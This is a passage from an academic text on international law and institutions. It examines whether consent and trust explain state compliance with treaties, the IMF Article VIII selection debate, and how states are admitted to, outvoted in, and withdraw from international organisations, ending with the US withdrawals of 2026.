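A state may also want to comply but lack the means. In *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), Tanja Börzel and colleagues examined thousands of violations of European Union law. Powerful members were the most likely to break the law, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. A small country's good record may therefore reflect weak bargaining power and competent civil servants as much as respect for the European Court of Justice.

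### Why members comply more than non-members

Comparing states that have joined a treaty with states that have not can be a badly misleading test of whether consent increases compliance, because states that would comply anyway may be more likely to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 60 would do what a treaty requires even if it didn't exist. These states have little to lose by joining, and 50 of them do. Only 10 of the 40 unwilling states join, perhaps to please an ally, and they go on as before. As a result, 50 of the 60 members comply, compared with 10 of the 40 non-members, even though the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour.

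| | Willing to comply anyway | Unwilling | Total | Share that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 10 | 60 | 83% |
| Non-members | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |

The compliance rate is 83 per cent among members and 25 per cent among non-members, although the treaty has not changed any state's conduct. The whole 58-point gap is a selection effect, because states that were already willing to comply were more likely to join.

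Now suppose that the treaty leads half of the 10 unwilling members to comply. Then 55 of the 60 members (92 per cent) comply, and the gap grows to 67 points. The treaty has raised compliance among its members by only about 8 points, so a researcher who attributed the whole gap to it would overstate its effect eightfold.

Comparing the same states before and after they join a treaty helps, because a state that was already willing to comply will behave the same way in both periods. But a state may change its conduct shortly before joining, in preparation, or join because a new government has already changed the policy. Political scientists cannot assign treaties to states at random, so they have to find other ways to make members and non-members comparable. Their most thorough debate about how to do this concerns a rule on foreign currency.

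### The IMF's Article VIII

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was set up to oversee the world's payments system. Article VIII of its founding agreement requires members to allow ordinary international payments, such as import bills and interest on foreign loans, without restriction and to make foreign currency available for them. Members can delay accepting this obligation for decades, but they cannot withdraw once they accept. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting or punish them for declining. It publishes each member's restrictions every year, so researchers can see who complied.

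Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used these records for 133 countries, averaging about 20 years of data each. She allowed for economic conditions that push governments towards restrictions, such as slow growth and sudden changes in import and export prices. She estimated that, other things being equal, a country had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments in a given year if it had not accepted Article VIII and a 69 per cent chance if it had. This 18-point gap grew to about 27 points two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, and had almost vanished by the sixth year.

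Simmons attributes the effect to reputation. A government that accepts the article tells investors what to expect, and its reputation suffers if it disappoints them. Several of her results fit this explanation. Governments complied more when other countries in their region did, which makes sense if investors compare neighbours. Countries known for the rule of law, which had the most reputation to lose, also complied more. Being a democracy made no clear difference. Pressure from the IMF is an unlikely explanation, because countries borrowing from it imposed restrictions more often.

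In Hurd's terms, a government that complies because it is worried about investors is acting from self-interest. If Simmons is right, consent increases compliance, but not for the reason Pellet gives. The governments in Simmons's study could have complied without thinking that the IMF had any right to direct them.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that most of the apparent effect came from selection. She noticed that the countries that eventually accepted Article VIII had begun to behave differently beforehand. About four years before they accepted, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF helped to produce this pattern, since its staff usually pressed a country to lift its restrictions first and only then to accept the obligation.

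To correct for selection, von Stein jointly estimated which countries accepted, which of those later imposed restrictions, and which of the others imposed them. Her model allowed for unmeasured influences, such as a finance minister's private commitment to open markets. If such an influence makes a country both more likely to accept and less likely to restrict payments, its effect will look like the treaty's in an ordinary comparison. The model estimates the correlation between the unmeasured influences on acceptance and those on restrictions, from −1 to +1. A negative number means that hidden influences favouring acceptance also discourage restrictions. The correlation was −0.53 for countries that had accepted and −0.34 for the others, though the second figure could have been due to chance.

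After this correction, accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that the article mainly screened out countries that did not intend to comply, because accepting it took so much effort. Investors could therefore infer a country's intention to comply from its acceptance.

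### What selection leaves open about trust

Von Stein mentions trust among the influences that researchers cannot observe directly. If trust improves compliance, it could do so through selection. In the example of 100 states, the 60 willing states might trust the institution that runs the treaty. Their trust would then lead them both to join and to comply, and it would account for most of the good behaviour even though joining changed nothing. But they might instead be willing because the treaty forbids something they never wanted to do. The figures would be 83 and 25 per cent in either case, so researchers could not tell from them which explanation was right.

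A selection effect therefore counts against the claim that consent causes compliance, but neither for nor against the claim that trust does. Von Stein's figure of −0.53 combines all the influences missing from her data. She suggests that these probably include commitment to sound economic policy and a wish for good standing with the IMF, both of which a country could have without trusting anybody.

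### The reply and a second method

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that countries do not accept Article VIII at random. If they did, investors would learn nothing from acceptance. But they argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain the governments that join. A government may join because it expects to comply and then face an unforeseen crisis, when its promise gives it an extra reason to keep complying.

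They also thought that good behaviour before acceptance might be an effect of the treaty, since a government planning to accept has reason to check first that it can comply. Von Stein had anticipated this objection and replied that countries imposed restrictions more often after the year of acceptance than during it, which would be strange if they were trying to build a reputation. Countries that eventually accepted had also behaved better than the rest more than four years beforehand, when few of them can have been preparing to accept.

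The statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model included a marker for the years after a country had accepted. Any country with that marker had by definition accepted, so the marker predicted the outcome perfectly, which prevents this kind of model from producing reliable estimates. Her other choices also mattered, particularly how she allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only her correction for hidden influences, the estimated effect one year after the last restriction rose from 12.9 to just 16.4 points. By that measure, hidden influences explain little of the gap between 13 points and Simmons's original 27.

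Simmons and Hopkins then tried to match 66 countries that accepted the article in the fifth year of a six-year period with similar periods in which a country had not accepted it. From 1,634 candidates they found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data. Each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated likelihood of accepting. The two groups were also close on average in openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement, which Simmons and Hopkins used as signs of a government's will to liberalise.

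In the year after acceptance, countries that had accepted were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their matches, with a wide range of uncertainty (3.9 to 43.1 points). In the year of acceptance, the estimated reduction was 17.7 points, and the range just included zero.

Matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. Two countries may have the same trade policy and the same record of restrictions while only one has a finance minister determined to keep markets open. But both sides found some effect in the early years, so consent to Article VIII probably did change what some governments did for a while. The size of that effect is uncertain, and neither side found evidence that it lasted. The rule is also unusual because investors can help enforce it by moving their money within days. Governments that break promises about prisoners or fisheries seldom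 face such a quick response.

### Easy treaties and demanding ones

High compliance may also reflect what states choose to promise. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment explains little of this compliance. In their view, most violations happen because a treaty is ambiguous, a government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or economic and social conditions change. They recommended clarifying the rule, helping the government and making every state's conduct visible. If they are right, states comply without much coercion, so legitimacy could be part of the explanation.

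Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

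Downs and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of treaties should account for their depth, which they measure by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that caps pollution at its present level is shallow if pollution was not going to rise. They also argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement because a state gains more by cheating on them.

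Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries whose tariffs both start at 100 per cent. Each country would like the other to cut its tariff while keeping its own. If one cheats, the other can retaliate by raising its tariff again for a time. With the payoffs they assume, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on their assumptions, including how much each country cares about the future, but the general pattern is not specific to tariffs.

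The model leaves out legitimacy, since its governments respond only to gains and losses. A government that thought it ought to obey would keep a deeper promise than the threat of retaliation could sustain. This suggests looking for the influence of legitimacy in deep agreements that states keep although nobody could force them to. Downs and colleagues saw very little evidence that deep cooperation could survive without better enforcement. Chayes and Chayes could reply that punishment does not supply trained inspectors to a government that lacks them. That is a good reason to help such a government, but it does not explain why a government that has inspectors would obey when it would gain by cheating.

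### Evidence from many treaties

Article VIII might be unusual among treaties. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not, though treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better. Article VIII is a rule about finance, so it belongs to the group with the best results. Coercion and self-interest explain this pattern more easily than legitimacy does. Traders and investors react when a government breaks a commitment, and an enforcement mechanism gives other states a way to react. If consent made rules effective mainly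 by making them legitimate, one would expect ratified human rights treaties to have done better, since their purposes are at least as worthy as those of a currency rule.

Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless think successful treaties work more through socialisation and norms than through long legal processes. Officials who attend the same meetings for years may come to agree on how a respectable government behaves, which is close to what Hurd means by legitimacy. But evaluations of treaties' effects do not record what those officials came to believe, and the officials could also learn to fear a bad reputation at the same meetings.

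A treaty can also fail to have its intended effect even if every member complies. A health convention may require vaccination campaigns that reach children who would have been vaccinated anyway. Rising incomes may also reduce child deaths in a country that ignores the convention. Changes in child deaths are therefore better evidence of whether the treaty is useful than of whether states obey it.

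*Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination rates, shows why ratification is a poor measure of trust. It notes that many governments adopt human rights treaties sincerely, but that others ratify with no intention of complying, to escape criticism or to join an international organisation. Ratification dates do not distinguish between the two groups. The study also reports that Simmons, in separate work, found weak evidence that ratifying this convention increased measles vaccination, but no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Differences in consent cannot explain the different results, because the same governments had made the same promise in both cases.

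### Whether people support rules their country agreed to

Surveys can measure belief more directly, and survey experiments avoid the selection effect because researchers randomly assign what each person hears. Reynolds, De Oliveira and colleagues (2018), in *Attitudes toward Consent-Based and Non-Consent-Based International Law*, asked Brazilians whether their country should follow an international obligation to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. One group heard nothing specific about the obligation's source. The others heard that it came from a multilateral treaty Brazil had joined, from the UN Security Council with Brazil taking part, or from the Security Council without Brazil.

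Support for compliance was similar in the first three groups. It was lower among people who were told that the Security Council had created the obligation without Brazil, especially highly educated people. These respondents were no less worried about sanctions or Brazil's reputation, so those worries don't explain their weaker support. Resentment at being left out is a likely cause, and it fits Pellet's idea that consent makes an obligation more acceptable.

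But the experiment supports a narrower claim than Pellet's. Mentioning a treaty did not raise support above the level in the group that heard nothing about the obligation's origin, perhaps because people assume their country has agreed to its obligations unless told otherwise. Mentioning a seat on the Security Council produced as much support as mentioning a treaty, although a Council member can be outvoted. These Brazilians may have cared about having a say rather than a veto. If so, an institution that gave every state a voice but not a right to refuse might lose little public support.

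Consent also seems to matter less to people with a stake in the outcome. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about trade barriers and told some of them that the barriers would break an international agreement. This reduced support for the government's policy among people without firm views on trade, but had little effect on people with strong views. The people most likely to lobby a government over a ruling may therefore care least that it promised to comply.

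The effect of international law on public opinion also varies by country. In experiments in Argentina, India and Israel, Yonatan Lupu and Geoffrey Wallace found that telling people about a violation affected support for the government differently in each. A nationalist public may even reward a leader for defying foreign judges. Approval by an international body can still influence people in very different political systems. When researchers asked people in Brazil and China about a hypothetical military intervention, United Nations approval affected their support more than whether the target was a democracy.

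### Confidence in international organisations

*The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen, compares surveys of citizens and of elites, such as politicians, officials and journalists, in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The surveys measured confidence in six international organisations, including the UN, the World Trade Organization and the IMF. Confidence was higher among elites than among citizens for all six organisations and in four of the five countries.

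This gap matters because officials decide whether to comply, and citizens influence them only indirectly. A poll showing that most voters distrust a court may be poor evidence of what the foreign ministry lawyers who advise on its judgments think of it. But elected politicians have to answer to those voters, so a minister who privately respects the court may still see an advantage in defying it.

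In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), the same three scholars tested what makes people regard an organisation as legitimate by varying descriptions of organisations in a survey experiment in four countries. People cared about fair and open procedures and also about results, especially in economic affairs. This roughly matches Buchanan and Keohane's standard, so perceived legitimacy depends on some of the qualities that might give an institution a right to rule. However, participants relied on the researchers' descriptions, whereas outside an experiment people usually learn about the IMF from politicians and the news.

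Dellmuth and Tallberg have also found that criticism of international organisations tends to change opinions more than praise does, and that national governments and campaign groups are more persuasive than the organisations themselves. A government that has just lost a case can therefore persuade people that the court lacks legitimacy, which then seems to justify defying it. If a survey finds low confidence in a court in countries that disobey it, the disobedience may have come first. Good conduct can also increase perceived legitimacy. People in great-power democracies may come to see a foreign armed group's war aims as more legitimate when they hear that it respects the laws of war.

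Confidence is close to trust, but not the same. Someone can be confident that the World Health Organization is competent and honest without thinking that it has a right to give her government orders. She also risks nothing by telling an interviewer that she has confidence in it, whereas a state that trusts an institution exposes itself to the institution's decisions. Some of her confidence may not be about the organisation, since Dellmuth and Tallberg found that people who trust others in general tend to have confidence in both national and international institutions.

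### Connecting belief with state conduct

The studies of treaties and the studies of opinion have complementary gaps:

| Study | Consent or belief measured | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons; von Stein; Simmons and Hopkins | Acceptance of Article VIII | Governments' restrictions on payments |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Mostly membership of a treaty | Effects on policy, health, trade and other matters |
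| Reynolds and colleagues | What people heard about the origin of a rule | Citizens' support for compliance |
| Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen | Confidence in international organisations | None; confidence is what they set out to explain |

Only the last study in the table measures anything like trust, and it does not track what states do. The Article VIII studies track state conduct but do not measure what officials thought of the IMF. Combining the results to show that trust increases compliance would require assuming that the officials who trusted the IMF were the ones who accepted its rule, and that trust, rather than worry about investors, kept them from breaking it.

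Research on individuals comes closer to testing the connection. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago and spoke to 804 again a year later. People who thought that the police and courts deserved obedience reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, even after he allowed for how likely they thought punishment was. But Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and someone who respects the law may be less willing to admit breaking it. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in 2017 and concluded that it had not established that such beliefs cause people to obey.

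Even firm evidence about motorists would not settle how governments behave, because a driver who respects the law can slow down without asking anyone, while a trade minister who respects a tribunal may need the agreement of the cabinet, the finance ministry and a legislature with many members from farming districts. Belief in an institution's legitimacy is more likely to determine compliance when an official can act alone and the stakes are modest. This may be why legal advisers can secure quiet compliance with hundreds of technical rules, while a ruling on territory goes to the president. It would also help explain why France and others left the optional clause once something important was at risk.

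Researchers could run a better test by surveying officials about an institution before it decides a case against their country. They would ask whether the officials thought its staff competent and honest and, separately, whether they thought it had a right to decide. They could then compare what governments did after similarly burdensome rulings against them, among states with similar resources and exposure to retaliation. If governments whose officials had trusted the institution complied more often, and kept complying after pressure from investors or allies faded, trust would be a likely cause. Membership alone could not explain the difference, because every state in the comparison would be a member.

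## Membership: who must consent, who may join and who may leave

Membership in an international institution is a continuing legal status, usually with dues to pay and meetings to attend. A state ratifies a treaty once, but it remains a member while the institution changes. Membership gives the state a voice in decisions, often as one vote among many, and exposes it to rules that nobody had thought of when it joined.

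In September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Only fifteen states sit on the Council, but its decisions bind all UN members under Article 25 of the UN Charter. In March 2005 the Council referred the conflict in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, although Sudan had not ratified the court's statute. Sudan became subject to the court through the UN, which it had joined in 1956, 46 years before the court opened.

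Membership requires the applicant's consent and usually that of the existing members. They also have a stake in the decision, because the newcomer will help make the rules they live under.

### Admission to the United Nations

Article 4 of the United Nations Charter opens membership to any peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and is able and willing to carry them out. The General Assembly decides on admission, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an applicant.

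By 1947 the Cold War had stalled this procedure. The Soviet Union would support Italy and Finland only if the Western powers also admitted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could attach such a condition to its vote. The judges ruled by nine votes to six that it could not, according to the Court's summary of *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948). They reasoned that the five conditions are exhaustive, because otherwise members would have an almost unlimited power to invent new ones, and that a demand to admit other states at the same time has nothing to do with the applicant's merits.

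The opinion was easy to evade. The judges held that a member's real reasons for its vote are beyond anyone's control, so the opinion governed only the reasons members state. They also called the five conditions "very wide and elastic" and let members consider any factor they could reasonably and in good faith connect with those conditions. A government that disliked an applicant's alliances could say it doubted that the applicant was peace-loving. In December 1955 the members ended the deadlock by admitting sixteen states on one day, including all five from the Soviet proposal, which looks very like the bargain the Court had ruled out.

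The United Nations is open in principle to every state, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members can keep an applicant out. In April 2024 the United States vetoed a recommendation to admit Palestine that twelve of the Council's fifteen members supported.

### Clubs of allies

Most organisations give their members even more freedom to choose whom to admit. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025) summarises Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs*, which argues that governments keep entry rules vague so that they can favour their friends. Members typically vote on an applicant, and few organisations check systematically whether the applicant already meets their standards. In *Members Only*, an interview with Davis, Genieser compares these organisations to golf clubs, where an applicant needs a sponsor, rather than to soccer teams, which select players on performance.

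In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) studied 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They left out bodies open to every state to focus on cases where members had a real choice. They measured political closeness by alliances and by how similarly states voted at the UN, and economic interest by trade. Their statistical model treats each membership decision as driven mainly by one or the other, and it estimates that politics was the main driver of 44 per cent of them, even though these organisations dealt with economic matters.

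Davis and Pratt give two reasons why a government might care about alliances when it joins a trade body. Trade makes countries richer, and richer countries can afford larger armies, so it is safer to enrich allies. A powerful state can also offer membership in return for support on security. The United States, for example, helped Japan into the world trade agreement without insisting that it first remove its substantial trade barriers. Turkey became a founding member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1961, although it could contribute little to the organisation's economic work.

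Stone (2023), reviewing Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs*, doubts that security is necessarily what draws allies into the same organisations. Allies often also share a culture, an ideology or an economic system, and any of these might be the reason. For most organisations, the data also show only which states joined, not whether the others were rejected or never applied. Gutner (2024), also reviewing the book, points to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created. Its 57 founders included Britain, Germany, France and India, none of them China's ally, and any member of the World Bank's main lending arm may join. Because Davis claims only a tendency, not a universal rule, this case does not refute her argument.

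These findings complicate the idea that membership expresses trust, because two governments may trust each other without trusting the institution. Davis writes that leaders use political alignment to decide "whom to trust as partners in multilateralism". But a government that helps an ally into a trade body may be confident only that the ally will stay on its side in a crisis, and may expect it to break the trade rules. The ally may join to please its sponsor without having any opinion of the body's officials.

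### Wide membership or demanding rules

Selecting members by friendship is especially harmful when an organisation needs demanding rules. Suppose twenty states each have ten dangerous chemical plants. Under a strict treaty with surprise inspections, only ten states would sign, but each would close eight plants, for a total of 80. Under a milder treaty, all twenty would sign, but each would close only three, for a total of 60.

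The wider treaty can do better if companies can move their plants. If three of the eight plants that each member of the strict treaty closes reopen in states outside it, that treaty removes only 50 plants worldwide. The two treaties do equally well if two plants per member move. Wide membership therefore matters more when outsiders can undo what members achieve, while a small, strict group may do better when the danger from each plant is local.

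One solution is to start with the ten willing states and admit others once they can meet the strict standard. This works only if the members hold newcomers to it. Davis finds that organisations often admit too many states for strategic reasons and can rarely expel them afterwards. The World Trade Organization had 164 members by 2023, and Stone links its deadlocked negotiations to the move of trade bargaining to smaller agreements. States may also be expelled for reasons unrelated to the organisation's own rules, as when the Universal Postal Union expelled South Africa over apartheid.

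Deciding whether to admit a state is hardest when that state is a rival. Carnegie's *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* observes that leading states may have security reasons for keeping rivals out but other reasons for letting them in. Suppose a treaty provides for inspections of dangerous plants, and a rival has half of them. Joining would give the rival information and a vote, but inspectors could not visit its plants if it stayed out.

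### Members who are outvoted

In September 2015 the European Union's interior ministers voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision at the Union's Court of Justice and lost in 2017, but Hungary still took nobody under the scheme.

All four had ratified treaties that let ministers decide such questions by qualified majority, so losing the vote was not in itself grounds for complaint. But a member's agreement to a voting rule does not justify every decision made against its wishes. A majority can more plausibly claim to bind an objecting member if the member accepted the voting rule on fair terms, the decision concerns a subject that members agreed to decide by vote, and the member has a real chance of winning other votes.

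Some arithmetic shows why this last condition matters. Suppose that nine states decide by simple majority and that each state's vote is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Each state will be on the winning side about 64 per cent of the time, which is more than half because its own vote sometimes decides the result. If five of the nine always vote together, they win every time. The other four win only when they agree with the bloc, which happens half the time if agreement is random and never if the two groups want opposite things.

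The four can still vote, but their votes no longer affect the outcome. If they joined expecting shifting majorities, the terms of their membership have changed without a treaty amendment. They might reasonably ask for a higher threshold or a right to opt out on the matters they care about most. The objectors in the case of the asylum seekers voted with the majority on much other European business, so they were not a permanent minority. Their better argument was that a country should decide for itself whom to admit, but they had already agreed to share part of that decision.

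Weighted voting gives some members more say than others. At the International Monetary Fund, votes mostly follow financial contributions. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent. This can be defended as protection for those who supply the money, but it is harder to defend when the Fund's conditions fall on people in borrowing countries, who have more at stake than the lenders but fewer votes. For most decisions, the European Union instead requires the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. This prevents a group of small countries from outvoting most of the Union's people, or a few large countries from outvoting most of its members.

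The right to leave also protects states that are outvoted. Among organisations founded since 1945, exit clauses are more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. A weak state may be willing to accept majority rule only because it can leave if the majority turns against it.

### States that never joined

A state outside an organisation cannot vote in it or leave it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article 2(6) of the UN Charter is in tension with this rule because it requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles, so far as is necessary for peace and security.

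Switzerland did not join the United Nations until 2002, and as a non-member it had to decide how to respond to Security Council sanctions. When the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on the white minority government of Rhodesia in 1966, Switzerland said that a neutral state could not submit to them, and agreed only to keep its trade with Rhodesia from growing. In 1990 it applied the Council's sanctions against Iraq in full, but presented this as its own decision, without accepting that the Council could bind it.

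In 1971, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on South Africa's occupation of Namibia. It held that the UN Charter articles on the Security Council's powers do not bind non-members, but that no state, member or not, could treat the occupation as lawful. On this view, the Council can help settle a question of legal status for all states, but it can give binding orders only to members.

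The moral position is similar. On Raz's service conception, a non-member should follow an order to stop selling arms to an invader if the Council is better placed than the non-member to identify the aggressor. The Council's 2001 order to rewrite criminal codes is harder to justify to a non-member, because states could reasonably disagree about how to define terrorism and a non-member had no part in choosing the states that would decide.

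The Council's composition weakens its claim in both cases. Its five permanent members can veto any action against themselves or their allies, so an outsider may suspect that whether the Council condemns an aggression depends on who committed it. That is a reason to examine the Council's findings closely, but it does not excuse arming an invader when the invasion is clear.

Nearly every state has since joined the United Nations, so the legal problem now rarely arises, but much of the moral problem remains. At any time, 178 of the 193 members have no seat on the Security Council, and states that gained independence after 1945 could only accept the Charter as it stood or stay out of the only organisation of its kind.

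### Whether staying renews consent

John Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

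Unlike Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard the ship asleep, most states chose to join the institutions they belong to. But an institution may have changed since a state joined, and leaving can still be dangerous. As with joining, a threat undermines consent in a way that losing a benefit does not. A state that leaves a trade agreement loses its lower tariffs simply because the exchange has ended. If the other members also threaten to cut off the state's electricity, its decision to stay is little evidence that it accepts their authority.

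The loss of benefits often seems bearable. In *Exit from International Organizations*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied economic organisations and found that withdrawing states suffered limited material losses on average. But they expected this partly because states choose carefully which organisations to leave. The states that stayed might therefore have suffered much larger losses if they had left.

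Continued membership is better evidence of consent when a country has considered leaving. In 1975, two years after Britain joined the European Economic Community, about two-thirds of its voters renewed the country's consent by choosing to remain. The Community later gained new members and powers, and in 2016 a narrow majority voted to leave. Stone reports Davis's suggestion that enlargement contributed to this result. Britain had promoted the admission of eastern European countries, but a larger and more varied union needed more majority voting, which reduced British influence. A country that consents to new members can thus undermine its own commitment to the institution.

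The UN Charter has no exit clause. The conference that adopted it in 1945 recorded that, in exceptional circumstances, the organisation would not force a member to stay, for example if an amendment changed the member's obligations in a way it could not accept. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in January 1965 because its enemy Malaysia had taken a seat on the Security Council. It resumed its place in September 1966. By then Malaysia's term on the Council had ended, General Suharto had taken power from President Sukarno, and his government had made peace with Malaysia.

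### Why states leave

Like Indonesia, about half of the states that withdraw from international organisations later return, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). The researchers found 488 exits from 534 organisations since 1914, including suspensions, which other members impose. States withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year worldwide. This rate has not risen recently, even though there are now many more organisations to leave. The researchers collected most cases from news reports, so they may have missed some quiet departures, particularly early ones.

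Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. A dissatisfied state first tries votes, money and diplomacy. If these fail, it threatens to leave, though by some calculations about 90 per cent of such threats come to nothing. States are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have diverged from other members', because they have more to complain about and less hope of winning a vote. Declining powers are also more likely to leave, since their bargaining position will get worse, while a rising power has less reason to hurry.

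A member can gain concessions by threatening to leave an institution. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union because of what it paid to deliver foreign parcels, especially Chinese ones. It won better terms and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Its complaint was about a price, so we cannot infer from the announcement whether American officials thought the Union dishonest.

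Populism and nationalism are poor general explanations for why states leave international organisations, since many populist and nationalist governments leave none. States are also no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers, as we would expect them to be if fear of being subject to others' discretion drove most withdrawals. But perhaps states that are wary of such organisations never join them.

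One state's departure does not usually lead others to leave, though they are more likely to do so when the departing state is powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left within five years. They may have copied Britain or shared its complaints. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, finds that the changes accompanying exits and threats to leave often strengthen the institution. The remaining members tend to agree more with one another.

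### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review he had ordered eleven months earlier. It described all the bodies as contrary to American interests, without giving a separate reason for each. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), also mentioned security, prosperity and sovereignty.

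Fewer than 66 memberships were at stake. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows, and some of these bodies, such as the United Nations University, have no member states. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of formal intergovernmental organisations on the list, out of about 90 to which the United States belongs. Their examples include two little-known commodity groups, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, but the list also includes the International Renewable Energy Agency, which has its own treaty and a large membership.

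The most important item was the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the first country to announce that it will leave. It gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and remains a party until 27 February 2027 under the convention's one-year waiting period (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Its separate withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after it gave notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025).

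Other departures needed less time. The United States left the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, in January. In late September it gave notice that it would leave GRECO, a European anti-corruption group that was not on the January list. Only Russia and Belarus had left GRECO before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

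The effects of the January order are hard to isolate because the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies, as Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) noted that week. For example, the United States sent no delegation to the November climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, but it had also stayed away the year before, before it announced that it would leave the climate convention. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that some participants were already discussing an American return if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028.

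### Whether leaving shows lost trust

A government might leave an institution because it no longer believes that the institution acts competently and in good faith. But a government leaving for another reason would send the same letter of withdrawal, so evidence of its motive has to come from what happens before and after it leaves.

| Motive for leaving | What one would expect | A case that fits |
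|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Complaints about competence or honesty, and a return after reform | The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s and returned in 2003, after budget cuts and new hiring rules |
| Domestic politics | Exit after an election or a budget cut, sometimes from several bodies at once | Canada left three organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s |
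| Bargaining | A specific demand, and a willingness to stay if others meet it | The United States and the Universal Postal Union in 2018 |
| A clash over purpose | Exit although the institution is doing what its members want | Japan left the International Whaling Commission after failing to end its ban on commercial whaling |

Even the UNESCO case is mixed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the United States also rejoined to win support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018 under Trump, returned in 2023 under Biden, and is due to leave again under Trump on 31 December 2026. Changes of president explain this recent pattern better than changes in American trust in the agency's management. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a working paper, argues more generally that a single exit often reflects the politics and preferences of the leaving country alone.

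Lost trust may still partly explain the American withdrawals of 2026. ABC News reports that the administration accused international bodies of exceeding their mandates and being inefficient, which are complaints about good faith and competence. But it also accused them of not adapting to American policies. Even an honest and capable climate secretariat could not satisfy a president who calls global warming a "con job", because he rejects its purpose.

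A government's choice of which bodies to leave may also reflect how much control it has in them rather than how much it trusts them. The United States stayed in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes, and kept its veto on the Security Council. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that the United States plans to leave smaller bodies that do not fit the administration's policies and where it has less influence. A government that stays where it can block decisions and leaves where it cannot may not trust either kind of institution. France's departure from NATO's integrated commands likewise showed that it wanted control over its forces, but France could still have had confidence in the alliance.

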